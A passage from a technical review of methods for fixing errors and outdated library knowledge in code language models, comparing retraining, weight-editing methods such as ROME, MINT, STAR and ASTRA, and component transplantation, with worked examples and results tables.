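The C++ scores are also hard to interpret because some prompts may call for insecure code. One published example is an instruction to create a string that will cause a buffer overflow. The original model does so, while the retrained one adds a size check. If other prompts are similar, a low score partly shows that the original model followed its instructions. The judge, a small language model, also wrongly flagged nearly 16% of safe programs and didn't check whether the programs worked. On separate tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, the retrained models lost about one point on average, although two Qwen3 models lost more on coding.

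For Java, prompting worked almost as well as retraining and took much less effort. When Thang and colleagues added an instruction to write secure code to the original models' prompts, 75.0% of the Java programs passed the judge, one percentage point less than after retraining. With the same instruction, only 51.6% of the C++ programs passed. Adding the instruction to the retrained models' prompts raised the pass rate for Java to 80.6% but lowered it for C++ to 82.9%.

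## Can wrong or outdated coding knowledge be fixed by rewriting weights?

Thang and colleagues changed a model's weights by training selected neurons on many secure programs. Model editing is more direct because it calculates the weight change from one or a few mistakes and their corrections. Researchers developed the best-known editing methods for facts, such as who is prime minister, and most work much less well on code.

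### Keys and values

If a feed-forward block's write vectors are the columns of a matrix W, and k is the list of its neurons' activations, the block's output is

v = Wk

Here k is a key, and v is the value the block returns for it. Suppose the key after `await wait_for(task, 5` is k*, and its value makes the model write a comma. An editor picks a value v* that would make the model write `)` instead, then looks for a change Δ to the matrix W such that (W + Δ)k* = v*.

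Many changes would do this. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the one that disturbs other keys least. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, describe this as a constrained least-squares problem. If r = v* − Wk* is the part of the value that is missing, the problem is to

minimise the average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary text, subject to Δk* = r

Let C be the average of kkᵀ over that text. The quantity to minimise is then the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. Adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = λk*ᵀ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The constraint then fixes λ, and the result is

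Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This is a column times a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. It moves every write vector along the same direction r, but by different amounts.

In a toy example, two neurons both have an activation of 1 at the failing token, and the edit has to add 1 to the lead of `)`. On other code, the square of the activation averages 4 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2, and the two activations are uncorrelated:

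| Edit | Change to neuron 1 | Change to neuron 2 | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Neuron 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

ROME puts most of the change on the neuron that is less active elsewhere.

The editor still has to find k* and v*. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) get k* by putting random text in front of the prompt several times and averaging the activations. They get v* by optimising the block's output until the model predicts the corrected answer. Only the last step, the change to the weights, comes directly from a formula.

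MEMIT, also from 2022, spreads the change over several layers so that it can make many edits at once. In 2024, Fang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit, which aims to leave a chosen set of keys completely undisturbed. Let P be the matrix that removes from a vector everything lying along those keys. Any change of the form ΔP then has no effect on them, since Pk = 0. For one edit, the smallest change of this form is

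Δ = r(Pk*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀPk*)

If the protected keys in the toy example activated only neuron 1, the whole change would go to neuron 2. If k* were a combination of protected keys, Pk* would be zero and no edit would be possible. A large and varied set of keys may leave no direction unused, so in practice an editor has to treat the least-used directions as free.

### Why code is harder to edit than a fact

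ROME and MEMIT require a fact to have a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris". Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) point out in *CodeUpdateArena* that code rarely has this form. They add that even the more flexible editing methods are designed for answers of fewer than about 10 tokens, while the programs in their benchmark average 175 tokens. A new function argument can require changes in several places, and a single wrong token can stop the program from running.

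Methods like MEMIT can be applied to code by treating the programmer's request as the subject and the corrected code as the object. Li and colleagues tested editing methods on code in roughly this way. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling such methods "fundamentally inapplicable" to code.

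They used 21,055 requests for short pieces of Python from the question site Stack Overflow, and edited the model to give the reference answer to each. Effectiveness is the share of edited requests that then produced exactly that answer, and generalisation is the share of reworded requests that did. For specificity, they took the five most similar other requests and checked whether the model's answers stayed exactly the same. These are the results for CodeLlama-7B:

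| Method | Effectiveness | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 4.8% | 0.5% | 68.6% |
| ROME | 48.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 8.2% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 93.7% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| A-GRACE | 93.6% | 64.5% | 37.5% |

Editing with ROME gave the model about half of the answers but also changed almost all of its answers to similar requests. ROME was also unreliable across models, with an effectiveness of only 3.4% on CodeQwen1.5. The methods did better when the task was to describe Python functions in words. On that task, ROME scored 73.9% for both effectiveness and generalisation in CodeLlama, but its specificity was still zero.

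GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores the activation at the last token of each edited request, along with a replacement output, and uses the replacement whenever a new activation is close enough to a stored one. Reworded requests hardly ever triggered the replacement. Li and colleagues measured the distances between activations and found that this was because rewordings were often no closer to the original request than different requests were. The same problem might explain ROME's poor specificity, if its keys for similar requests were almost identical.

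A-GRACE, Li and colleagues' version of GRACE, averages the activations over all the tokens and trains a small network to bring rewordings closer together. They say it keeps a similar level of specificity. This is true for describing code, but for writing code, CodeLlama's specificity fell from 92.9% to 37.5%.

The study probably understates what editing can do, because it counted a working program as wrong unless it matched the reference exactly. The researchers also took their choice of layers to edit from earlier work on Llama-2 and mostly used the same settings for all three models.

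### Editing a sparse replacement layer

Xue and colleagues suspect that ROME does so much damage because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Their method, TCPE, replaces the feed-forward block in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b-Instruct with a transcoder. It then uses ROME's formula to edit the write vectors of only those transcoder features whose activation at the failing point exceeds a threshold. In the main experiment, it edited 69 of the 16,384 features.

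The task was to translate 600 Java functions into D, a much less common language. Each function had ten tests. Xue and colleagues grouped the failures by compiler message, chose four groups that made up about 58% of the programs that did not compile, and corrected an example of each by hand. They then edited the model with these corrections and repeated all 600 translations:

| Method | Targeted failures fixed | Working translations broken | Accuracy afterwards |
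|---|---|---|---|
| TCPE | 32.9% | 6.9% | 64.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 2.6% | 61.3% |
| LoRA | 29.1% | 10.4% | 60.3% |
| ROME | 29.8% | 16.2% | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 7.1% | 22.3% | 47.2% |

The original model translated 57.5% of the functions correctly. The percentages imply that ROME fixed 42 targeted failures and broke 56 working translations, while TCPE fixed 46 and broke 24. TCPE's advantage over ROME therefore comes almost entirely from breaking fewer working translations.

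The rise from 57.5% to 64.0% slightly overstates the effect of the edit, because inserting the transcoder had already raised accuracy to 58.3%. The 64.0% is also the best result from the eight thresholds that Xue and colleagues compared on the same 600 functions. The other seven thresholds gave accuracies between 61.5% and 62.5%, about the same as putting examples in the prompt.

In another experiment, they edited only the more than 16,000 inactive features and fixed almost nothing. They conclude that the active features carry the relevant knowledge. But this result was inevitable, because a feature with zero activation adds nothing to the output, whatever its write vector.

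A blind comparison gives better evidence for the value of sparse features. Xue and colleagues looked at the code that most strongly activated 50 transcoder features and 50 ordinary neurons, and judged 33 of the features interpretable but only 4 of the neurons. When the model mistakenly stored a string's length in the wrong type of integer, one of the most active features was one that responded to tokens such as `str` and `.length`.

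HumanEval scores also suggest that the edit was precise. TCPE left the score at 29.3%, while ROME lowered it from 28.7% to 26.8% and MEMIT lowered it to 21.9%. Even so, Xue and colleagues present TCPE as a tool for understanding edits, not as a practical way to make many of them. It requires training a transcoder first, and they tested it on only one pair of programming languages.

### Patching one or two neurons

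ROME changes the write vectors of a whole layer. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, introduced a method called MINT that usually changes only one or two neurons. When the model ranks a wrong token first, MINT does the following:

1. Score the feed-forward neurons by combining their activations with gradients, to find those that contribute most to the wrong token.
2. Calculate a direction that leads from the wrong token to the right one.
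3. Simulate a change in that direction to candidate neurons, and patch the one that helps most.
4. Repeat until the right token comes first. If it does not after a set number of patches, restore the original weights.

For the second step, MINT uses the output matrix to find a vector for each token, whose logits come as close as possible to 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The direction d is the vector for the right token minus the vector for the wrong one, rescaled to a standard length. A neuron's write vector w then changes as follows:

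w becomes (w + αd) / (1 + α)

MINT uses the smallest α that makes the right token as likely as possible. The new write vector is a weighted average of the old one and d, so a large α replaces most of the old vector. Unlike ROME, MINT does not account for how active the neuron is on other code in this calculation.

Gu and colleagues tested MINT on single lines of Python, assembly code and Bash commands. In CodeLlama-7B, its exact-match scores were 3.9% to 18.5% higher than those of the best earlier methods. MINT was also 32% to 75% faster across the two models tested. To correct a longer answer, MINT works through it one token at a time under teacher forcing. Li and colleagues argue that this makes MINT hard to apply to whole programs.

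### Calculating many neuron changes together

The successor to MINT is STAR, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*. It first disables each layer in turn and selects those whose removal changes the model's error most. Within those layers, it chooses neurons by activation and gradient, as MINT does. It then solves Δk* = d by least squares. The smallest solution is

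Δ = dk*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

This is ROME's formula with C replaced by the identity matrix, so STAR, like MINT, does not account for how active each neuron is elsewhere. In the toy example, STAR would give the two neurons equal shares.

STAR does not apply Δ directly. It takes up to ten small steps, in which Δ sets how far each weight moves and the gradient sets whether it goes up or down. It can also correct several mistakes in one batch. The table shows the percentage of tokens that matched the reference on CoNaLa, a set of one-line Python tasks:

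| Model | Unedited | MINT | STAR, one mistake at a time | Gradient descent, in batches | STAR, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 76.6 | 82.5 | 94.7 | 90.9 | 94.9 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 80.8 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 99.3 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 71.3 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

STAR took less than half as long as MINT to fix each mistake. Ordinary gradient descent was even faster, and in OpenCoder it was just as accurate.

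These scores show only that the edits took effect, because Gu and colleagues tested each model on the same examples they had used to edit it. They also reflect lenient scoring: before editing, CodeLlama scores 76.6% here but 0.3% in Li and colleagues' study, whose requests come from the same source. Li and colleagues required the whole answer to match, while the STAR experiments scored individual tokens and gave the model similar solved examples in the prompt.

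A separate test measured side effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Generalisation is the effect on other examples with the same correct token, and specificity is the absence of an effect on examples with different correct tokens:

| Model | MINT: generalisation, specificity | STAR: generalisation, specificity | Gradient descent: generalisation, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.11 | 0.99, 0.04 |
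| StarCoder2-7B | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.93, 0.68 | 0.96, 0.34 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.38, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.53 |

MINT changed almost nothing beyond the example it corrected. The same was true of a version of STAR that edited far fewer neurons than the standard one and scored at most 0.02 on generalisation. Editing very few neurons may therefore store one answer without correcting the underlying mistake.

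A high generalisation score can be misleading, because the related examples all share one correct token. An edit that promoted this token everywhere would score well on generalisation and badly on specificity. The results for STAR and gradient descent in CodeLlama fit this pattern. A Bash example from StarCoder2 shows how an edit can promote a token in the wrong place. The correct command ended in `path/to/job.sh`, but the model wrote `script/to/script.sh`. After MINT corrected the second `script` to `job`, the model wrote `job/to/job.sh`, which has the right file name in the wrong folder. STAR caused the same error when applied in batches, but after gradient descent the model wrote the whole command correctly.

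### Teaching a model that a function has changed

Liu and colleagues tested a more realistic goal, teaching a model about a change to a library so that it can write programs that use the change. Their benchmark has 161 invented updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages, with 670 programming tasks. One update gives numpy's `argsort` function a new argument, `reverse`, which sorts in descending order. The updates are invented because information about real ones is likely to end up in future models' training data.

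A program counts as a success only if it passes every test with the new version of the function and fails at least one with the old version. This rules out programs that solve the task without the update. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the information: putting the documentation in the prompt, fine-tuning with LoRA on the documentation, and fine-tuning with LoRA on two solved tasks that used the update. In the last case, they also mixed in examples of an unrelated update. The table gives Pass@1 in percent:

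| Model | No information | Documentation in the prompt | LoRA on documentation | LoRA on solved tasks | HumanEval, before and after LoRA on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 39.8 → 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 | 49.3 → 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 | 67.1 → 37.3 |

Training on the documentation had almost no effect, so learning to reproduce a function's description did not teach the models to use the function. Training on solved tasks worked much better, and in these small models it also beat supplying the documentation. Part of the gain came from practice with the format. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, training only on unrelated updates raised the success rate from 2.6% to 9.6%, compared with 34.8% when the training included the relevant update.

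This training also severely damaged ordinary coding ability in two of the three models, as measured by HumanEval. On the benchmark's own tasks, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 used the new feature more often after training but wrote fewer working programs. The share that passed the tests with the new library, whether or not they used the update, fell from 46.8% to 38.7%.

How well documentation works compared with changing the weights depends heavily on the model. With the documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 succeeded on 34.1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 58.7%, twice the best result from fine-tuning a small model. Retrieval is therefore likely better for a model that uses documentation well, and it carries no risk of damaging the weights.

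The benchmark is less suited to obsolete features such as the `loop` parameter of `wait_for`. A call that leaves out `loop` works with both the old and the new version of the library, so it would fail the second half of the success test. *Mind the Gaps* deals with outdated calls of this kind by editing neurons.

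## Are the neurons blamed for an error the ones to change?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that the component behind an error is also the best one to change. MINT and STAR search for the neurons that contributed most to a wrong token, then change those neurons. When Gu and colleagues introduced STAR, they called these "buggy neurons", meaning neurons that help cause a failure and are also useful for fixing it. ROME is based on a similar assumption about layers.

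A toy example shows why it may not be. Suppose that after `await wait_for(task, 5` the comma leads the closing bracket by 2 logits, and a repair has to put the bracket ahead by 2. Two neurons are active:

| | Activation | Effect on the bracket's lead, per unit of activation | Effect needed if only this neuron changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 causes the whole error, but changing neuron 2 can correct it with an edit only a quarter as large, because neuron 2 is more active. Neuron 2 is therefore the better one to edit, unless it is also very active on other code.

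### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers first challenged this assumption in general language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could already complete correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, the form of activation patching used to choose the layer that ROME edits. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, then restored the feed-forward activations around one layer at a time. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the model at different layers.

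Contrary to the assumption, edits did not work best where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easily ROME succeeds. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But tracing was no more useful on reworded prompts, where ROME's success varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in those results, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points.

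Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to answer the same noisy prompts that tracing uses. Tracing helped most in the last case, where it added at most 3.2 points, but that kind of edit has no practical use. The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up across several other layers.

Causal tracing may still correctly show where a model carries a fact. It also helped identify the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better at that token than at others. The finding is only that tracing doesn't show which layer to edit. It was tested on short English facts in two fairly small models, so it may not apply to code.

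A newer study suggests that the answer depends on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. They compared average results across layers, not the best layer for each fact. In LLaDA-8B, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream-7B, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in later layers where tracing found little. Two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing is unlikely to explain the difference.

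### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also use the assumption in reverse, treating a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behaviour is. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with truthful answers in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had selected the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding mean-difference vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch found that these heads worked much better than 16 random sets of the same size.

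They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the selected one, and both were about as good as training all the heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five each worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The results show that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour comes from. But they don't show that the random heads contained information about truth. The trained edit added

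(a · o) × Wb

to the residual stream, where o holds the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch restricted b, which sets the direction, to the chosen heads. They did not restrict a, which sets the strength, so an edit at a random head could still use information from a more relevant head in the same layer.

Location also mattered a lot for the simpler mean-difference vectors. Finding the right heads can therefore help in practice, even if a good enough edit would work elsewhere. Yan and Yao saw a similar effect with security flaws. The same kind of vector reduced vulnerabilities more at heads chosen by ablation than at heads chosen by probes.

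### When the right location is known

None of these studies established for certain where the model stored the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it shows only whether the two agree. They therefore planted information in known weights by training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and allowed each group's details to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

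They then tried to remove the details of three groups while keeping the rest. To score each method, they calculated the chance that it had altered a random weight from the target set more than a random weight outside it. A method that ignored location would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, three existing methods, including AlphaEdit, scored 0.515 at best.

For comparison, they ran a simple training method that could change only the correct weights. It removed the addresses about as well as the best existing method and did less damage to the model's general abilities. When they then trained the edited models on other people's details, fewer of the removed addresses came back than with the existing method. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, the two methods did equally well on this test.

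Knowing exactly where information is stored can therefore help, at least when removing it. Adding a new answer may require less precision, because an edit can override the old information without changing the weights that hold it. Information that researchers have confined to 5% of the weights may also be easier to remove than information learned in ordinary training.

Even strong causal evidence may not show where to retrain a model. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied AI agents that asked for clarification when the request was clear. In five model families, they found a layer where changing the activation along one direction turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. They then trained LoRA adapters on the same corrections, either in the layers around that one or throughout the model.

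Restricting the training was reliably better in only one family, Qwen2.5-3B. There, the restricted version passed all the tests that Zavattari and colleagues had set in advance, while training every layer made the model skip too many questions that it should have asked. The restricted version failed in three other families, and in the fifth its result changed between repeated runs. The researchers wrote two rules for predicting where restriction would help, but both gave wrong predictions for new models.

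### Comparing blame with the best patch

In *Mind the Gaps* (October 2026), Gu and colleagues tested the assumption on outdated library calls and introduced a repair method called ASTRA. They used 622 Python tasks (PyEvo) and 708 Rust tasks (RustEvo), each of which needs a function that has changed. The models were MiniCPM5-1B, OpenCoder-8B and OxCoder-9B.

For each fault, the neurons in selected layers were ranked in two ways. The first ranking measured how much each neuron contributed to the score difference between the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. The second measured each neuron's share of a calculated patch that could change any neuron in those layers.

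They then compared the top neurons in the two rankings, dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If two sets of 100 neurons have 30 in common, for example, the overlap is 30/170, or 0.18. The average overlap was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the model and benchmark, and none of the 1,332 faults had an overlap above 0.29. Unrelated sets would overlap by about 0.02. The neurons blamed for an error are therefore much more likely than random ones to appear in the best patch, but most of them do not appear in it.

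The toy example at the start of this section shows why. A neuron's blame depends on its activation and on what its write vector currently does. Its share of the patch also depends on its activation, but not on the write vector's current direction, because the patch can change that direction.

The overlap is weaker evidence against locate-then-edit than it seems, because the second ranking comes from the researchers' own solver. A solver set up with different priorities would select different neurons. ASTRA also uses the first ranking to choose which neurons to change, and it still repairs most of the faults. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch can succeed on many different sets of neurons.

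Gu and colleagues also compared the changes that the solver made to different neurons. The average cosine between these changes was at most 0.009 in absolute value, so they describe the changes as nearly orthogonal and conclude that no single direction would suit all the neurons. But positive and negative cosines cancel out in an average. If half the changes pointed one way and half the opposite way, the average would also be close to zero, yet one direction would be enough. Averaging the absolute values of the cosines would be a better test.

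### How ASTRA calculates a patch

ASTRA needs a description of the new function, a task that uses it and a correct program. In the example of `wait_for`, the correct program closes the bracket where the model wants to add the obsolete `loop` argument. The method has four steps:

1. **Find the failing tokens.** Run the model on the correct program under teacher forcing, with the prompt written in four different ways. A token fails if it leads its strongest rival by less than 5 logits, so some tokens fail even though the model ranks them first. The shortfall is called the deficit.
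2. **Choose the neurons.** Score each neuron by its direct contribution to the leads of the failing tokens, then keep the highest-scoring neurons in a quarter of the layers.
3. **Calculate the patch.** Solve one system of linear equations to find changes to the write vectors that remove all the deficits together.
4. **Repeat.** Rerun the altered model and correct any tokens that still fail, using the same neurons, for up to ten rounds.

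The score in the second step is a form of direct logit attribution:

score(j) = sum over failing tokens t of |m(j,t) × (c(t) · w(j)) / s(t)|

Here m(j,t) is the activation of neuron j at token t, and w(j) is its write vector. The vector c(t) converts a change in the residual stream into a change in the token's lead, and s(t) is the scale of the final normalisation. The score ignores the sign because an edit can make a neuron that favours the wrong token favour the right one.

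For the third step, let d(u) be the direction that raises the lead of token u by one unit while changing the other tokens' scores as little as possible. The change to each write vector is

change to w(j) = D(j) × sum over failing tokens u of λ(u) × m(j,u) × d(u)

The weight D(j) is small for neurons that are very active on unrelated prompts, so the patch mostly avoids them. The only unknowns are the strengths λ(u), one for each failing token. They come from solving Aλ = γ, where γ is the list of deficits and

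A(t,u) = (c(t) · d(u)) / s(t) × sum over chosen neurons j of D(j) × m(j,t) × m(j,u)

Each entry A(t,u) is the effect that correcting token u has on token t's lead. This effect can be large when both tokens activate the same neurons.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives some support for avoiding neurons that are active elsewhere. In models with specially designed feed-forward units, edits had the fewest side effects when made to units that were rarely active. Units whose output matched a recognisable token were, if anything, worse to edit.

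### Why the tokens need a joint solution

Suppose a program contains `await wait_for(task, 5`, where the next token should be `)`, and later `print(total`, where it should be `,`. In both places the rival is the other token, and the right token's lead is 3 logits too small. Three neurons can change:

| | Activation at `wait_for(task, 5` | Activation at `print(total` |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 |
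| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 |

Let d be a direction that raises `)` over `,` by one logit, and set the weights and scales to 1. One unit of correction for the first token adds d to neurons 1 and 2. This raises the first lead by 2 but lowers the second by 1, because neuron 2 is active in both places. Correcting the second token has the opposite effect, so A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] and the equations are

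2λ₁ − λ₂ = 3

−λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 3

The solution is λ₁ = λ₂ = 3. Neuron 1 changes by 3d and neuron 3 by −3d. The two corrections to neuron 2 cancel, so it does not change.

Correcting one token at a time gives a different result:

| Step | λ₁ | λ₂ | First token's deficit | Second token's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct the first token | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Correct the second token | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
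| Correct the first token again | 2.625 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.125 |

Each correction partly undoes the previous one. The deficits shrink in this example and would eventually disappear, but a real repair involves many more tokens. Faults averaged between 85 and 293 failing tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, counting each token once for every version of the prompt in which it failed.

### Results on Python and Rust

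After each repair, the model had to solve the original task without any information about the new function. The table gives Pass@1 in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Unrepaired | ASTRA | STAR | AlphaEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | PyEvo | 7.4 | 40.2 | 25.1 | 17.0 | 7.7 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | RustEvo | 6.2 | 77.1 | 45.2 | 26.4 | 11.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B | PyEvo | 17.4 | 61.9 | 39.7 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
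| OpenCoder-8B | RustEvo | 37.1 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 52.4 |
| OxCoder-9B | PyEvo | 20.3 | 47.3 | 44.1 | 37.1 | 45.2 |
| OxCoder-9B | RustEvo | 32.5 | 82.8 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 20.1 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 35.8 |

ASTRA had the highest score in every row, but its lead over STAR and LoRA on Python tasks with OxCoder-9B was not statistically significant. ASTRA took 2.7 seconds per repair on average, compared with 5.8 for STAR and 1.3 for LoRA.

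The comparison somewhat favours ASTRA, because Gu and colleagues tuned its settings on an eighth of the tasks and left the other methods at their defaults. Leaving those tasks out hardly changes the averages (65.9% for ASTRA and 47.8% for STAR), but the other methods might still have done better with tuned settings.

More importantly, each repair used a correct solution to the same task the model faced in the test, with only the prompt worded differently. A score of 66.7% therefore doesn't mean that the models learned to use the new functions in other programs. The comparison between repair methods is still useful because they all received the same solution, but the gain over the unrepaired models may come partly from storing the solution to each task.

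A second test used a short specification unlike any of the four prompts. ASTRA's average on a third of the tasks rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the average for the unrepaired models fell from 17.4% to 13.6%. The repairs therefore don't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. But the specification named the required function, and the task was the same.

The repairs corrected the intended kind of error. In Rust, the share of answers that did not compile fell from 44.8% to 11.6%, and the share that avoided the required function fell from 24.8% to 2.2%. In Python, 44.7% of the answers still failed a test, down from 72.0%. Some of those failures may come from mistakes in the rest of the program, which could explain why the Python scores are lower.

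### How much the choice of neurons matters

Gu and colleagues also changed one part of ASTRA at a time, using a third of the tasks:

| Change | Loss in Pass@1, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct the failing tokens one after another | 34.2 |
| Require a lead of 1 logit instead of 5 | 31.4 |
| Choose neurons by activation times the gradient of the prediction error | 11.0 |
| Choose neurons by activation times the gradient of the lead | 8.1 |
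| Use one version of the prompt instead of four | 6.5 |
| Use two versions and half as many neurons | 4.4 |

Calculating the patch well mattered more than choosing the neurons well. When ASTRA corrected the tokens one after another, it averaged about 31%, compared with STAR's 46% on the same tasks. Using a smaller margin also caused a large loss, which shows that a token's narrow lead under teacher forcing often disappears when the model generates freely.

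The effect of choosing different neurons varied greatly between models. On Python tasks with OpenCoder-8B, choosing neurons by ASTRA's own score gave 61.1% Pass@1, compared with 25.0% and 27.9% for the two gradient-based scores. With OxCoder-9B, the choice of score made no significant difference on either benchmark.

The gradient-based scores include a neuron's effects through later layers, so they should give a fuller account of what caused the error. But ASTRA calculates both its patch and its own score from direct effects alone. The neurons it chose needed smaller changes than those chosen by gradients, typically by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2. Larger changes are riskier because they make the linear equations less accurate. The best way to choose neurons may therefore depend on how the patch is calculated, not only on which neurons caused the error.

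None of these comparisons included randomly chosen neurons, which were the crucial control in Wang and Veitch's experiment. If random neurons in the same layers worked nearly as well, there would be little reason to look for the neurons behind an error.

The location of the patches is also weak evidence of where the models store outdated knowledge. ASTRA never chose a layer in the first 58% of the model and almost always chose the last three, as expected from a score that counts only direct effects on the output. The patches changed the direction of the write vectors rather than their length, so amplifying or suppressing the same neurons would probably not have worked.

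### Side effects and separate repairs

To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired each model on one HumanEval problem at a time and tested it on 32 others. They repeated this for 132 problems. The table shows the average change in BLEU, a measure of how closely the output matches a reference text:

| Model | AlphaEdit | STAR | LoRA | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | −10.8% | −1.7% | −0.2% | −4.1% |
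| OpenCoder-8B | −1.4% | +0.2% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| OxCoder-9B | −4.8% | −1.6% | −2.4% | −2.0% |

ASTRA's side effects were small on the two larger models and greater on the smallest, where each repair changed a larger share of the neurons. But the models predicted the other programs under teacher forcing, and nobody ran the predicted code, so some programs could have stopped working even if BLEU changed little. The test also used repairs of ordinary Python problems, not of outdated library calls.

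Gu and colleagues made every repair separately, starting from the original weights each time. The 66.7% is therefore an average over thousands of edited copies with one repair each, not the result for a single model with all its outdated calls corrected. Combining the repairs could be difficult because they all change neurons in the late layers. A repair that changes 0.5% of a model's neurons, all in a quarter of its layers, changes 2% of the neurons in those layers, so fifty such repairs with no overlap would change every neuron there. Later repairs could then undo earlier ones, just as correcting one token can undo the correction of another. In principle, ASTRA could put the failing tokens from many faults into one system of equations, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

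## Can a part be replaced with one from another model?

ASTRA and the other editing methods calculate a correction from examples of the right answer. If another model already calls `wait_for` correctly, copying the part responsible might be simpler. No published study appears to have moved an attention head, neuron or layer from one code model to another and run the programs that the altered model wrote. The closest evidence comes from experiments that copy activations, methods that combine or retrain whole models, and replacements of parts in small image classifiers.

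### What has to match

The new part must read and write vectors of the same length as the part it replaces. Llama-2-7B uses activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and Llama-2-13B uses vectors of 5,120, so an attention head from the larger model does not fit into the smaller one.

Even if the lengths match, the same direction can mean different things in the two models. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the lead of `)` over `,` is the first number in model A but the second in model B. A neuron in A with the write vector (2, 0) adds 2 to the lead per unit of activation. In B, the same neuron adds nothing to the lead and changes whatever the first number represents there. Its activation would also be wrong, because the neuron compares the residual stream with a pattern written in A's directions.

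If a matrix R converts A's activations into B's, a researcher can translate the neuron by multiplying both its pattern r and its write vector v by R. Here R swaps the two numbers, so the write vector becomes (0, 2) and raises the lead again. The neuron's activation also stays the same, because (Rr) · (Rx) = r · x for any swap or rotation. If B's vectors are shorter than A's, no R can do this exactly for every activation, because some information is lost.

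The part must also do a job that can be separated from the rest of the model. A head that finds the innermost open bracket probably relies on earlier layers to mark open brackets. If the new model's earlier layers mark them differently, the head may not find them. Xue and colleagues avoided these problems by training their transcoder to imitate the block it replaced.

### Models that share an ancestor

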